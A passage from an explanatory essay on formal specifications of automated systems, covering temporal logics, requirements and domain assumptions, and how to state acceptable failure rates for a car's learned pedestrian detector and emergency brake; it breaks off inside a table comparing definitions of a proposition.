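# Helping domain experts write formal specifications, with and without machine learning

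## What a formal specification is and why domain experts are needed to write it

A formal specification states, in a language with a mathematical meaning, what a system must do, so that a computer program can check whether the system does it. Formal specifications come from formal methods, the branch of computer science that applies mathematics to designing and checking systems. Researchers have worked on these methods since the 1960s, and some of the results are in daily use. *Automatically Engineering Trusted Software* (Brun, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) mentions a compiler with a machine-checked proof of correctness, used in Airbus control systems, and verified cryptographic code, used in Firefox and Chrome.

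A formal specification usually begins as a requirement, a statement in ordinary language of what people want from a system. For example, the engineers of a car's automatic emergency brake might require that when a pedestrian is within 30 m, the system issues the brake command within 1.1 seconds. A domain expert judges whether 30 m and 1.1 seconds are the right numbers. This is a person who knows the system's field, such as vehicles, medicine or power plants, but has no training in formal methods. A formal-methods specialist translates the requirement into logic.

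### A question with three inputs

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes it as taking three inputs: a model of the system, a model of its environment, and a property. The verifier outputs "yes" or "no". It typically supplies a counterexample with a "no", which is a run of the system in which the property fails. Some tools also supply a proof with a "yes". For the brake, the system model covers the controller and the car, the environment model covers the road and the people on it, and the property is the braking requirement.

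A proof is only as useful as the property it establishes and the assumptions it relies on. As Brun and colleagues put it, a proof of correctness means "correct with respect to the specification". If the environment model doesn't include people stepping out from behind parked vans, the proof doesn't cover those cases. A badly chosen property also limits what a proof shows. Brun and colleagues give the example of a sorting program, whose output must be in order and must also be a rearrangement of the input. If the specification leaves out the second condition, a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it.

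Validation means checking that the specification matches what people meant. It is harder to automate than verification, which compares two formal objects, because what people meant is in their heads.

### Traces and the logic of time

Specifications like those for a brake are about the order and timing of events. They describe traces. A trace is a record of what was true, or which values a sensor measured, at each moment of one run. The simplest statements about a trace are atomic propositions, which are either true or false at each moment, such as "a pedestrian is within 30 m" (*near*) or "the brake command is on" (*brake*).

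Linear temporal logic (LTL) combines atomic propositions with operators for time. It goes back to *The Temporal Logic of Programs* (Pnueli, 1977), which proposed a single approach to verifying both sequential and parallel programs by reasoning about when events happen. The operator G means "always", F means "eventually" and U means "until". Signal temporal logic (STL) adds measured quantities and real time, so an operator can carry an interval in seconds. For each formula, the table gives one trace that satisfies it and one that does not. In the first three rows, each trace has three moments separated by semicolons, and a dash marks a moment when none of the propositions holds.

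| Formula | Meaning | Satisfied by | Violated by |
|---|---|---|---|
| $G(\text{near} \rightarrow \text{brake})$ | Whenever a pedestrian is near, the brake command is on | –; near and brake; brake | –; near; near and brake |
| $F\ \text{brake}$ | The brake command is on now or at some later moment | –; near; brake | near; near; – |
| $\text{brake}\ U\ \text{clear}$ | The road becomes clear, and the brake command is on at every moment before that | brake; brake; clear | brake; –; clear |
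| $F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake}$ | The brake command is on at some point in the next 1.1 seconds | Command comes on after 0.8 s | Command comes on after 1.3 s |
| $G_{[0,40]}\ (\text{speed} < 100)$ | Speed stays below 100 km/h for the next 40 seconds | Speed between 80 and 95 throughout | Speed reaches 101 after 12 s |
| $\text{brake}\ U_{[0,3]}\ (\text{speed} = 0)$ | The car comes to a halt within 3 seconds, with the command on until it does | Command on from the start, halt after 2.4 s | Command goes off after 1.5 s, halt after 2.8 s |

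The timed "until" is the basic operator, from which the other two are defined. *ReasonSTL* (2026), a paper on translating English into STL, defines it for finite traces. There, $\varphi\ U_{[a,b]}\ \psi$ holds at moment $k$ if $\psi$ holds at some moment $k'$ between $k+a$ and $k+b$, and $\varphi$ holds at every moment from $k$ up to, but not including, $k'$. "Eventually" is an "until" whose first condition is always true, so $F_{[a,b]}\,\psi = \top\ U_{[a,b]}\ \psi$. "Always" means that $\psi$ is never false in the interval, so $G_{[a,b]}\,\psi = \neg F_{[a,b]}\,\neg\psi$. Time is counted in whole steps, so the deadline of 1.1 seconds becomes 11 steps for a recorder that samples ten times a second.

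Small differences in meaning between a formula and its English counterpart matter. Someone who asks a driver to "keep braking until the road is clear" would probably not complain if the road never cleared and the driver never stopped braking. The formula with U is false on that trace, because U requires the awaited event to occur.

STL itself comes from work on electronic circuits and other systems with continuous signals. Maler and Nickovic (2004), in *Monitoring Temporal Properties of Continuous Signals*, built it on a bounded part of an older real-time logic. In a later article Maler and Ničković give a typical property: a signal $x$ always stays below 6 in absolute value, and whenever a trigger rises, $|x|$ drops below 1 within 600 time units and remains there for at least 300. The second half becomes

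$$G\,(\text{trigger rises} \rightarrow F_{[0,600]}\ G_{[0,300]}\ |x| < 1),$$

with an "always" nested inside an "eventually".

The braking requirement looks simpler:

$$G\,(\text{distance} \le 30 \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake}).$$

The formula translates the English sentence faithfully, but it is a poor specification of a brake. A controller that switches the command on for a hundredth of a second once every second, and leaves it off in between, satisfies it. The engineers who wrote the sentence surely meant the brake to stay on, but the sentence doesn't specify whether that means until the car stops, until the pedestrian has left the lane, or for at least two seconds. The logic can express any of these, much as Maler and Ničković's property does with its 300 time units, but choosing between them takes knowledge of cars and pedestrians. A less obvious problem is that a test drive on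 which no pedestrian comes within 30 m also satisfies the formula. This is called vacuous satisfaction, which means that the formula holds only because the situation it concerns never arises.

### What people want and what the machine can do

Writing the formula correctly is only part of the job, because most of what people want from a system happens outside the computer. Jackson (1997), in *The meaning of requirements*, distinguishes the machine, meaning the computer and its software, from the environment where it will be installed. A requirement is a condition on the environment. Jackson uses "specification" more narrowly, for a condition on the events and states that the machine and environment share, such as sensor readings and motor commands. We can call this a machine specification to distinguish it from the broader "formal specification".

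Jackson and the computer scientist Pamela Zave tied the two together with a third element, the domain assumptions: facts about the environment that hold whatever the machine does. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, write the relation as

$$D, S \models R,$$

where $D$ stands for the domain assumptions, $S$ for the machine specification and $R$ for the requirement. In any world where the assumptions are true and the machine behaves as specified, the requirement must hold. Jackson insists that $R$ has to follow from the other two with no further knowledge of the environment. Anything the argument silently relies on belongs in $D$.

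His example is a lift. Passengers want the car to come to their floor and stop there. The computer can only switch the motor on and off, set its direction and read sensors in the shaft, so whether the car stops at the floor also depends on physical facts. The sensor at a floor comes on when a rising car is 8.25 inches below it, and a rising car travels another 8 inches after the motor stops. A program that cuts the motor when the sensor comes on leaves the car a quarter of an inch low, which is close enough for passengers to step out. If wear lets the car travel 12 inches after the motor stops, the same program still meets its specification but leaves the car almost 4 inches too high.

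The brake works the same way. Suppose the requirement is that a car at 50 km/h does not hit a pedestrian standing 30 m ahead. In 1.1 seconds the car covers 15.3 m. If it then brakes fully at 7 m/s², a plausible figure for a dry road, it needs another 13.8 m and stops with 0.9 m to spare. At 5 m/s², on a wet road, it needs another 19.3 m and hits the pedestrian, even though the brake command came on time. The 30 m figure also assumes that the pedestrian detector is right, since the controller receives only the detector's output. In a modern car the detector is a learned component, meaning that engineers trained it on data, and it will sometimes miss people. People have to decide how often it may do so, because logic cannot settle that question.

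Bennaceur and colleagues tested a system of this kind, a learned pedestrian detector with a conventional brake controller, in a driving simulator. They varied the weather and the pedestrian's size, clothing and direction of crossing, and found scenes in which the car failed to brake properly. These involved children, who look small to the camera, people crossing from left to right, and bad weather. As they acknowledge, the search covered only factors they had thought to include. They allow three repairs to such a failure: developers can change the system, restate the requirement, or narrow the conditions under which they claim it holds. A formal-methods specialist can show that each repair restores the relation between system, requirement and conditions, but other people have to decide whether it is acceptable to sell a car whose braking is not guaranteed in fog.

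Some requirements can't be met because the necessary equipment is missing. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a passenger's request if that passenger gets out early. This requirement is easy to write in logic, but no program can satisfy it because conventional lifts can't detect which passenger pressed which button. Somebody who knows lifts would spot this at once. Looking back on her work with Jackson, Zave wrote that for requirements, the environment "is the only thing".

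### Two kinds of knowledge and four ways to join them

Writing a specification worth proving a system against takes knowledge of the domain (how far a car slides in the rain, which sensors fail and when, what operators do under pressure) and knowledge of logic (what U means, when a formula holds vacuously, which properties a verifier can check). For Jackson, the machine specification is the boundary between these two kinds of expertise. It lets programmers work without knowing the environment and requirements engineers reason about the environment without knowing the program. This division of labour is efficient, but someone still has to write the specification.

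Few people can write a formal specification alone, because it requires both formal methods and domain knowledge. Formal methods take considerable mathematical training and a great deal of effort. Brun and colleagues report that the verified compiler Airbus uses needed about 100,000 lines of proof for 42,000 lines of code. Domain knowledge takes years of practice to acquire, and much of it is never written down. People also do not always know precisely what they want, and they leave out whatever seems obvious to them, as our brake engineers did when they failed to mention that the brake should stay on.

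One way to combine domain knowledge with skill in logic is for a specialist in logic to interview the expert and write the formulas. But such specialists are scarce, and an expert who cannot read the formulas has no direct way to catch a misunderstanding. Even people with some training find formulas hard to read. Alternatively, the expert can learn the logic. This removes the go-between but requires a training course, which is hard to justify for an anaesthetist who will write five specifications in a career.

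A tool can also hide the logic from the expert. In one approach, the expert fills in a sentence template or draws a diagram, and the software produces the formula by fixed rules, so the same input always yields the same formula. The expert can then express only what the tool's designers provided for. In another, the expert writes freely and a learned model, now usually a large language model, translates the text into a formula. This is the easiest approach for the expert, but it offers the weakest guarantees about the result. Brun and colleagues warn that general-purpose models may misread a field's jargon. They report the best results when a model proposes a candidate, a person or a checking program responds, and the model tries again. The gains they cite, often 30 to 50% in the accuracy of code or the detection of bugs, come from software development, so they are weak grounds for expecting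 similar gains among clinicians or plant operators.

In practice, people combine the four approaches. A specialist may use a language model to write the first draft, and users of a template tool still need someone to explain what the templates mean.

### Why the question has become more pressing

For most of the history of formal methods, proofs took so much work that few teams attempted verification, and it was mainly those teams who worried about the quality of specifications. Artificial intelligence is changing this. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 programme thesis of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, Ammann argues that AI agents now produce software far faster than anyone can check it, and that AI should therefore do the modelling and proving as well. Nobody has to trust the AI that finds a proof, because a small, reliable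 program can check the proof. No such program exists for the specification, so as proof search grows, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", which people must understand and audit for themselves.

The argument about trust is stronger than the evidence about speed. Ammann claims that agents write more software in an hour than human teams used to write in months. As support, Ammann cites a case in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit, which would have taken human engineers an estimated 2 to 17 weeks. Only the upper part of that range amounts to months, and Ammann does not state how long the model took. The existing toolkit also defined what the new program had to do. A new brake or infusion pump has no finished original to copy, so someone still has to decide what it should do.

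The remaining human work may still be substantial. A full formal specification can be longer than the program it describes and, as Brun and colleagues observe, almost as hard to validate as the code. If AI makes proofs easy to produce, people will want to verify many more systems, and someone competent will have to approve a specification for each one.

ARIA has reorganised its programme around this prospect. It moved £18 million, originally meant for training AI models, into tools for modelling and verification, and one strand of that work concerns how people and AI write and review formal documents together. Ammann lists several capabilities this strand should develop. Authoring tools would let a team move back and forth between informal intentions and formal text, or between text and diagrams. Elicitation tools would help people articulate goals and assumptions, including knowledge that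 is tacit or scattered over several parties. Auditing tools would reveal edge cases, counterexamples and hidden assumptions, to give people good reason to trust a specification before they rely on a proof based on it. These are still aims, and the programme runs until the end of 2027. Ammann concedes that how much AI can contribute depends on how reliable the models turn out to be.

Specifications contain choices about how much risk is acceptable, and the people who write them are often not the ones who live with that risk. Better tools will not remove this difficulty. In a related strand of work, ARIA wants methods that help groups with different interests deliberate over such choices, even when their attitudes to risk are only partly known.

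## Deciding how much failure is acceptable

The braking requirement gives the car 1.1 seconds to issue the brake command after a pedestrian comes within 30 m. The car needs that allowance because its pedestrian detector is a learned component and will sometimes miss people. Before the 1.1 seconds can go into a formula, someone has to work out how many misses the rest of the car can compensate for, and someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

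### Why "never fail" doesn't work

The obvious specification for the detector is that it finds every pedestrian in every image. Requiring a correct result every time makes sense for ordinary software. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) gives the example of a program that computes taxes, where a single wrong result for a valid input counts as a bug. Engineers who train a model expect some wrong predictions and judge the model by how well it fits its purpose, usually by its accuracy on a sample of examples. For some hard problems they would be happy with 30% accuracy, while for others 99% is only mediocre.

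If the specification for a pedestrian detector is "never fail", every detector will fail verification, because the verifier will find an image in which it misses someone. A detector that misses one pedestrian in a million gets the same result as one that misses half of them, so the result doesn't help a manufacturer choose between the two.

Nobody can write this specification formally anyway. An image is a grid of numbers to a computer, so "every image containing a pedestrian" would need a formula that picks out the right grids in any weather and from any camera angle. *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) points out that no exact characterisation of a pedestrian exists. Extracting the number and positions of pedestrians from an image without error would already solve the detection problem.

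Engineers use machine learning here because they lack a definition. They have training data instead, which Marko, Möhlmann and colleagues (2020) describe as an implicit specification in *Challenges of engineering safe and secure highly automated vehicles*. This specification can go out of date. Their example is the Covid-19 pandemic, when pedestrians began to wear masks and detectors trained on older pictures might have needed retraining.

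Seshia (2021), in *Formal Specification for Machine Learning Systems*, treats the missing definition ("How do you specify 'a car'?") as one of three challenges. Another is that formal methods traditionally deal in true and false, while machine learning deals in costs and rewards. There is also a gap between data, from which machine learning starts, and formulas, from which verification starts. Seshia suggests learning specifications from data to close that gap, and logics such as STL, which can also measure quantities, to reconcile truth values with costs. For the missing definition, Seshia's advice is to specify the whole system before its learned parts. For an automatic brake this gives

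$$G\,(\text{dist}(\text{car}, \text{object}) > \Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest acceptable gap. The formula mentions neither pixels nor the detector's output. In a simulator, software can compute the distance whether or not the detector sees the object.

Some of the detector's errors then stop mattering. Seshia shows two images that a neural network misclassified in an emergency-braking experiment. One error did not matter for the car, and the other was a hazard.

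Some requirements do have to mention what is in the picture. The computer scientist Matthew Dwyer proposed a way to test these requirements at a September 2025 seminar, which Chechik, Kang and colleagues document in *Specification Engineering*. Engineers describe the relevant scenes in English, using a glossary of terms from the field, and train a generative model to produce matching images. Each image is very likely, but not certain, to match its description, so some apparent failures of the detector will be failures of the image generator.

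### What the brake can absorb

Even when the whole system is specified, people who know cars still have to judge how bad each kind of failure is, how much slack the physical system has, and whether errors come one at a time or together. None of these can be derived from logic. The brake example, in which all numbers are illustrative, shows how the three interact.

We can start with the slack. At 50 km/h, with braking at 7 m/s², the car needs 13.8 m to stop. When a pedestrian is standing 30 m ahead, the car can therefore travel another 16.2 m before it has to brake, which takes 1.17 seconds. In general, with distance $d$, speed $v$, braking rate $b$ and a delay $t_b$ before the brakes take hold, the time left for detection is

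$$T = \frac{d - v^2/2b}{v} - t_b.$$

Suppose the detector processes 10 frames a second and the first frame falls exactly at 30 m. The car can still stop in time if the detector misses the first 11 frames and finds the pedestrian in the 12th, but not if it misses the 12th too. The 12th frame comes 1.1 seconds after the first, which is where the 1.1 seconds in the braking requirement come from. Cheng, Luttenberger and Yan (2023), in *Runtime Monitoring DNN-based Perception (via the Lens of Formal Methods)*, describe the same danger, in which a perception module running at 10 frames a second keeps missing an object until even full braking cannot prevent a collision.

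| Conditions | Stopping distance once the brakes act | Time left for detection | Successive misses the car can absorb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h, dry road (7 m/s²) | 13.8 m | 1.17 s | 11 |
| 50 km/h, wet road (4 m/s²) | 24.1 m | 0.42 s | 4 |
| 50 km/h, dry road, brakes act after 0.2 s | 13.8 m | 0.97 s | 9 |
| 50 km/h, wet road, brakes act after 0.2 s | 24.1 m | 0.22 s | 2 |
| 60 km/h, dry road | 19.8 m | 0.61 s | 6 |

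The deadline of 1.1 seconds is right only for the first row. On the wet road with slow brakes, the car would have to detect the pedestrian at 42 m for that deadline to be right. An engineer who knows brakes would probably raise this at once and ask for a longer detection range, a shorter deadline or a lower speed in the rain.

The probability of 12 misses in a row depends on whether the misses are independent. Suppose the detector misses a pedestrian in 10% of frames. If each miss is independent of the others, the probability of 12 in a row is $0.1^{12} = 10^{-12}$, or one encounter in a trillion. Now suppose the detector never detects 1% of pedestrians, perhaps because of their size or clothing, and misses the others in about 9% of frames. Engineers who count missed frames will find a miss rate of about 10% in both cases, but in the second case the probability of 12 misses in a row is about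 1 in 100, ten billion times higher.

Successive frames look much alike, so it is a poor assumption that misses are independent, even for pedestrians the detector usually finds. If the detector misses 80% of the frames that follow a miss, and still misses 10% of frames overall, the probability that it misses all of the first 12 frames is $0.1 \times 0.8^{11}$, or about 1 in 116. The failures that Bennaceur and colleagues found in simulation, with children and in bad weather, also suggest that misses cluster.

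The pattern of errors determines which repairs are worth making. If misses are independent, each extra frame of slack makes a collision ten times less likely, so better brakes or a faster camera help a great deal. But they do almost nothing when the detector misses a pedestrian in every frame. Those cases require a better detector or a different kind of sensor.

The car cannot count the pedestrians it misses while driving, because it has no independent record of who is there. Cheng and colleagues list indirect checks, such as comparing the detector's output with another sensor's, with the laws of physics or with its own earlier output. Comparison with earlier output can reveal a pedestrian who is detected only intermittently, but not one who has never been detected.

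Failures also differ in how much harm they do. A car that brakes after the 12th miss hits the pedestrian at about 9 km/h on a dry road and about 33 km/h on a wet one. If the car never brakes, it hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h. All three traces violate "the car does not hit the pedestrian". Ranking them by harm takes a trauma specialist's knowledge of injuries, which logicians usually lack.

Cheng and colleagues distinguish four kinds of wrong output for a single image: a missed object, a ghost object that isn't there, a wrong class and a wrong size. Mistaking a pedestrian for a cyclist may be harmless, since the car should brake for both. If the detector reports a pedestrian as smaller than they are, the software may place them too far away and brake late. The object's position also matters. Marko and colleagues observe that misclassifying a pedestrian in front of the car can be far more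 serious than misclassifying a house well away from the street.

Ghosts are dangerous too, because braking hard for one endangers the car behind. Engineers can usually reduce misses by letting the detector report a pedestrian on weaker evidence, but it will then report more pedestrians who don't exist. At 10 frames a second, the detector processes 36,000 frames an hour. If one frame in 10,000 contains a ghost and the car brakes for each, it makes 3.6 needless emergency stops an hour.

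Requiring two successive detections before braking would cut this to one stop in about 2,800 hours, if ghosts are independent, but it would use up one frame of slack. It would do little to prevent stops caused by a picture of a person on the side of a bus, which stays in view for many frames. It would also introduce a new failure, because a detector that finds a pedestrian only in every other frame would never trigger the brake, even though it never misses twice in a row.

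Too much caution can also cause problems. Marko and colleagues warn that false detections severely reduce a vehicle's performance and users' acceptance of it. If engineers assume the worst possible behavior from everyone else on the road, the vehicle may drive so cautiously that other drivers overtake it dangerously.

### Ways to write the tolerance down

After experts judge how much failure the system can tolerate, a specialist can express that limit in several forms, each requiring the experts to choose different numbers.

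**A distance bound.** Girard-Satabin and colleagues limit the error in what the detector reports. Their framework, CAMUS, makes the simulator that produces the images part of the specification. A list of settings $s$ describes each simulated scene, including the weather and the number and positions of pedestrians. The simulator $g$ turns the settings into an image, and the perception component $p$ tries to recover the settings from it. Perfect perception would mean $p(g(s)) = s$ for every scene. The relaxed version allows an error of up to $\varepsilon$:

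$$\forall s \in S,\quad \lVert s - p(g(s)) \rVert \le \varepsilon.$$

This removes the need to define a pedestrian, because a pedestrian is now whatever the simulator draws when its settings include one. Somebody still has to choose $\varepsilon$ and how to measure distance. If only the pedestrian's position along the road counts, the brake's slack helps to set the limit, because at 50 km/h each metre by which the detector overestimates the distance to the pedestrian uses up 0.07 seconds of it. If the number of pedestrians also counts, somebody must decide how many metres of position error are as bad as one missing person.

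The bound must hold for every scene the simulator can generate, so it is still a "never" requirement, though with a margin. It covers real roads only as far as the simulator resembles them. There is little evidence that the method works. Girard-Satabin and colleagues describe a toy problem in which a small network decides whether the lower half of a black-and-white image contains a white pixel, which represents an obstacle. Such an obstacle can be defined exactly, so the toy problem doesn't need the distance bound. They leave its results to a later version of the paper.

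**A time bound.** The braking requirement already has this form. The corresponding condition on the detector is

$$G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{detected}),$$

where *near* means that a pedestrian really is within 30 m, whatever the detector reports. At 10 frames a second, this rules out runs of more than 11 misses while someone is near.

A time bound is easy to explain, but this one allows the same delay wherever the pedestrian appears. If a child steps out from behind a van 20 m ahead, the car has 0.45 seconds before it must brake. At 13 m, it can't stop in time. In both cases, a trace can satisfy the braking requirement even though the car hits the child. Engineers could set separate deadlines for several distances, but they would also have to say what they expect of the car when even immediate braking would be too late.

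**A signed margin.** A formula in STL is true or false on a trace, but STL also has a numerical version, which specialists call robustness. It is positive when the trace satisfies the formula and negative when the trace violates it, and its size shows by how much. For a simple comparison it is the difference between the value and the limit, and the other rules build on this:

$$r(x > c,\ t) = x(t) - c, \qquad r(\neg\varphi,\ t) = -r(\varphi,\ t),$$

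$$r(\varphi \wedge \psi,\ t) = \min\big(r(\varphi, t),\ r(\psi, t)\big),$$

$$r(G_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) = \min_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} r(\varphi,\ t'), \qquad r(F_{[a,b]}\,\varphi,\ t) = \max_{t' \in [t+a,\,t+b]} r(\varphi,\ t').$$

An "always" requirement is scored at the worst moment in the interval, and an "eventually" requirement at the best. Suppose an expert sets the smallest acceptable gap at 0.5 m. A car that stops 0.9 m from the pedestrian scores +0.4, and a car that stops 0.3 m away scores −0.2, even though it hasn't hit anyone. Engineers can search for dangerous scenes by changing the simulation step by step in whatever direction lowers the score.

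If one part of a formula is in metres and another in km/h, an expert has to put them on a common scale before scoring, because otherwise the minimum compares 2 m directly with 5 km/h. A formula can also score high because it is satisfied vacuously. The implication "if a pedestrian is within 30 m, then brake" means "no pedestrian is within 30 m, or brake", and the score of an "or" is the larger of its two margins. If the nearest pedestrian on a drive was 45 m away, the score is at least 15, even though the drive never tested whether the car brakes for pedestrians.

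**A probability bound.** This form admits that failures will happen and limits how often. In ARIA's programme thesis, Ammann proposes to express specifications as probabilistic claims in temporal logic. For the brake, such a claim might be

$$P\big(G\,(\text{dist} > \Delta)\big) \ge 1 - \delta \quad \text{for each encounter with a pedestrian}.$$

The last phrase matters as much as $\delta$. Even at a limit of one failure in a million encounters, a million cars with 100 encounters each a year would produce 100 failures a year. Somebody also has to say which pedestrians the average covers, because a system can meet a limit over all pedestrians while failing one small group much more often.

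Designers can divide the limit among the parts of the system. Such an error budget might allow the detector to cause six failures in ten million encounters, the brakes three and the controller one, for a total of one in a million. Adding the shares is safe even when failures coincide, because overlap can only make the total smaller. Multiplying failure rates, however, assumes that the failures are independent. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in a thousand, multiplying predicts that both will miss one in a million, but the true rate may be higher because fog can blind both.

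Budgets can also lead people to overlook that improving one part of a system may make the whole worse. Kästner and colleagues discuss an image-captioning system where this happened. Researchers corrected the output of its object detector for a picture of a teddy bear, and the caption got worse because the system added a person wearing glasses. They suggest that the later components had favored a more plausible sentence over an accurate one.

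Checking a small failure probability by testing takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, engineers need about three million independent encounters without a failure. If they then change the detector, the result no longer applies to the changed detector.

**A bound on harm relative to doing nothing.** Some systems operate where people already come to harm, so a limit on total harm would blame the system for accidents it didn't cause. Ammann suggests an upper bound on the probability of a harmful outcome compared with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. One way to write it is

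$$P(\text{harm} \mid \text{system acts}) - P(\text{harm} \mid \text{system does nothing}) \le \delta.$$

For an emergency brake in a car with a human driver, "doing nothing" means leaving the driver to brake alone. Its meaning is less clear for a driverless car, because a car that does nothing at 50 km/h is a hazard. Marko and colleagues use a related standard for automated vehicles, a "positive risk balance" compared with vehicles under human control.

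The comparison can also hide a transfer of risk. Suppose that in 100,000 encounters drivers would injure 10 pedestrians without the brake and 4 with it, but needless stops would injure 3 people in the cars behind. Total injuries fall from 10 to 7, so the system passes even with $\delta = 0$. But the brake injures three people who would otherwise have been unharmed. An expert can estimate these numbers, but the estimates don't settle whether the exchange is fair.

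### A rule whose parameters carry the judgement

For some rules, experts can supply their knowledge as numbers, while the specialist works out and proves the formula that uses them. One example is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which researchers at Mobileye and Intel introduced for automated driving. *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety* (Hasuo, 2022) describes each RSS rule as a condition paired with a "proper response". The car can check the condition from current positions and speeds, without predicting the future. The proper response is a way of driving that avoids a collision if the car starts it while the condition holds.

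For a car following another in a single lane, the condition is that the gap is larger than

$$d_{\min} = \max\left(0,\ \rho\,v_r + \frac{a_r\rho^2}{2} + \frac{(v_r + a_r\rho)^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v_f^2}{2b_f}\right),$$

where $v_r$ and $v_f$ are the current speeds of the rear and front cars. The other four symbols are the parameters that somebody has to set.

| Parameter | Meaning | Example value |
|---|---|---|
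| $\rho$ | Longest time the rear car may take to start braking | 0.3 s |
| $a_r$ | Hardest acceleration of the rear car during that time | 2 m/s² |
| $b_r$ | Hardest braking of the rear car that is still comfortable | 4 m/s² |
| $b_f$ | Hardest emergency braking of the front car | 8 m/s² |

The formula describes the worst case. During the response time $\rho$, the rear car accelerates as hard as it can and covers $\rho\,v_r + a_r\rho^2/2$. It then brakes comfortably from its higher speed. The front car brakes as hard as it can from the start, and the formula subtracts its stopping distance. The proper response is to begin comfortable braking within $\rho$ seconds, and Hasuo proves that no collision follows. It is enough to check the start and the moment when the rear car stops, because the gap is always smallest at one of the two.

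At 50 km/h for both cars, the example values give a safe distance of 18.4 m. If the response time is 1 second instead of 0.3, the distance grows to 34.4 m. If the engineers keep 0.3 seconds but count braking at 6 m/s² as comfortable, the distance shrinks to 9.7 m. The theorem holds in all three cases, so it can't be used to choose among them. According to Hasuo, the values come from traffic laws, regional customs and the specifications of the vehicles.

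The guarantee also depends on how other road users behave, because a car cannot avoid a collision if others close in on it from every side. RSS therefore assumes that everyone follows five informal principles, including "Don't cut in recklessly" and "Right of way is given, not taken". Experts have to turn these into mathematical conditions for each driving situation. Hasuo also excludes freak events, such as a comet that stops the front car instantly. Under RSS, the party that broke the principles is liable for a crash. This makes RSS partly a proposal for assigning blame, which manufacturers may find as attractive as the proof.

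The theorem takes positions and speeds as given, but a real car gets them from sensors. One way to allow for missed frames is to add their duration to the response time $\rho$. With 11 missed frames, $\rho$ rises from 0.3 to 1.4 seconds, which increases the safe distance at 50 km/h from 18.4 to 44.2 m. Keeping such gaps in city traffic would encourage other drivers to cut in.

RSS needs new formulas for each situation, but sometimes a usable limit already exists. Chechik and colleagues summarise a talk by the computer scientist Ekaterina Komendantskaya on "a missing spec", the common complaint that learned components come with no specification because engineers obtained them from data. She replied that people often know the critical distance or the critical dose beyond which the whole system becomes unsafe, and that such a limit can serve as a specification. If a neural network chooses a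 drug dose from a patient's temperature and blood pressure, nobody has to define the ideal dose for every patient before requiring

$$G\,(\text{dose} \le \text{critical dose}).$$

She called these cases a "sweet spot" for formal verification. As a demonstration, she used Vehicle, a language for specifying neural components, to verify the safety of a simple autonomous car controlled by a neural network with imperfect information about its surroundings.

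Domain experts can supply the limit without learning any logic. But an upper limit doesn't prevent underdosing. A pump that never delivers any drug satisfies the formula above, and for many patients too little is as dangerous as too much. Known limits also tend to come from settings where a person could make exceptions. A clinician may exceed a usual maximum for good reasons, so the person who writes the specification has to find out whether the limit is absolute.

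### Who may accept the risk

A brake engineer may know better than anyone that the detector misses one pedestrian in 100, but that doesn't give the engineer the right to accept the risk on behalf of pedestrians, who didn't buy the car and may never learn what tolerance its maker chose. Pedestrians have a strong claim to a say, but they usually can't estimate the consequences of a missed frame. A sound procedure needs both the engineer's estimates and the pedestrians' views on acceptable risk, and it should record which statements are factual claims and which are decisions. A test can refute the claim that the car needs 13.8 m to stop, whereas accepting one collision in a million encounters is a decision that someone with the authority to make it has to answer for.

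ARIA treats how much failure is acceptable as a research question. Its October 2024 call for proposals offered £3.4 million to teams from economics, law and the social and political sciences for work lasting up to 18 months. According to its programme page, ARIA is funding six teams. In May 2026, Ammann described the aim as specifications that come "defensibly close to what affected publics would endorse on reflection".

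Some of the proposed work concerns how to find out what people will accept. The 2024 call suggests processes of public deliberation and also societal risk curves, which are already in use in nuclear energy and aviation. Such a curve, or F-N curve, shows how often ($F$) accidents kill at least a given number of people ($N$). Regulators can draw a limit of the form

$$F(N) \le \frac{C}{N^{\alpha}}.$$

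With $\alpha = 1$, accidents that kill at least ten people must be ten times rarer than accidents that kill at least one. With $\alpha = 2$ they must be a hundred times rarer, which expresses a special aversion to disasters. Choosing $\alpha$ is a value judgement, and stating it as a number lets people see and dispute it. The curve adds little for a single car's brake, where most accidents involve one pedestrian, but it would be more useful for a power grid or a chemical plant.

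Other work concerns disagreements that remain after people have talked. The 2024 call asks for bargaining methods that combine different goals and tolerances for risk. One possibility is to merge the parties' accounts of what the system should achieve and avoid into a single score for every trace.

The way the groups' ratings are combined can change which setting wins, as an invented example shows. Pedestrians and drivers must agree on a sensitive, medium or lenient setting for the detector, and each group rates how much better each setting would be than no agreement. Pedestrians give the three settings 10, 6 and 1 points, and drivers give them 1, 4 and 8. If we add the points, the sensitive setting wins with 11, against 10 and 9. The mathematician John Nash's bargaining solution multiplies them instead, and the medium setting wins with 24, against 10 and 8. Multiplying favours settings that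 give every party something. It also gives the same winner if one group doubles all its ratings, whereas adding lets a group gain influence by exaggerating.

No bargaining formula determines who takes part. Needless braking endangers people in the cars behind, but this example leaves them out, and including them might change the result. The ratings are also hard to obtain, since few people have a settled view on whether one missed pedestrian in 10,000 is tolerable, and their answers may change with the wording of the question. No one has yet shown that such methods can produce a number that engineers can use and the people at risk would accept.

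## Fixing the vocabulary and the assumptions about the world

The formula for the braking requirement, $G\,(\text{near} \rightarrow F_{[0,1.1]}\ \text{brake})$, contains two atomic propositions. A verifier treats them only as labels, so a proof would be equally valid whatever *near* meant. Before anyone writes a formula, the people involved need a glossary that links each proposition to something a person or an instrument can observe. They also need a list of assumptions about the environment, such as how quickly the car slows on a wet road. Domain experts can write and correct both documents in ordinary language.

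### The pedestrian in the street and the pedestrian in the log

A test car records what its detector reports, so the easiest definition of *near* is "the detector reports a pedestrian within 30 m". For a car travelling at 50 km/h, the table compares this definition with one based on what is actually in the street.

| What happens | *near* = the detector reports someone within 30 m | *near* = someone is within 30 m |
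|---|---|---|
| The detector finds a pedestrian at 30 m and the brake command follows 0.1 s later | Satisfied | Satisfied |
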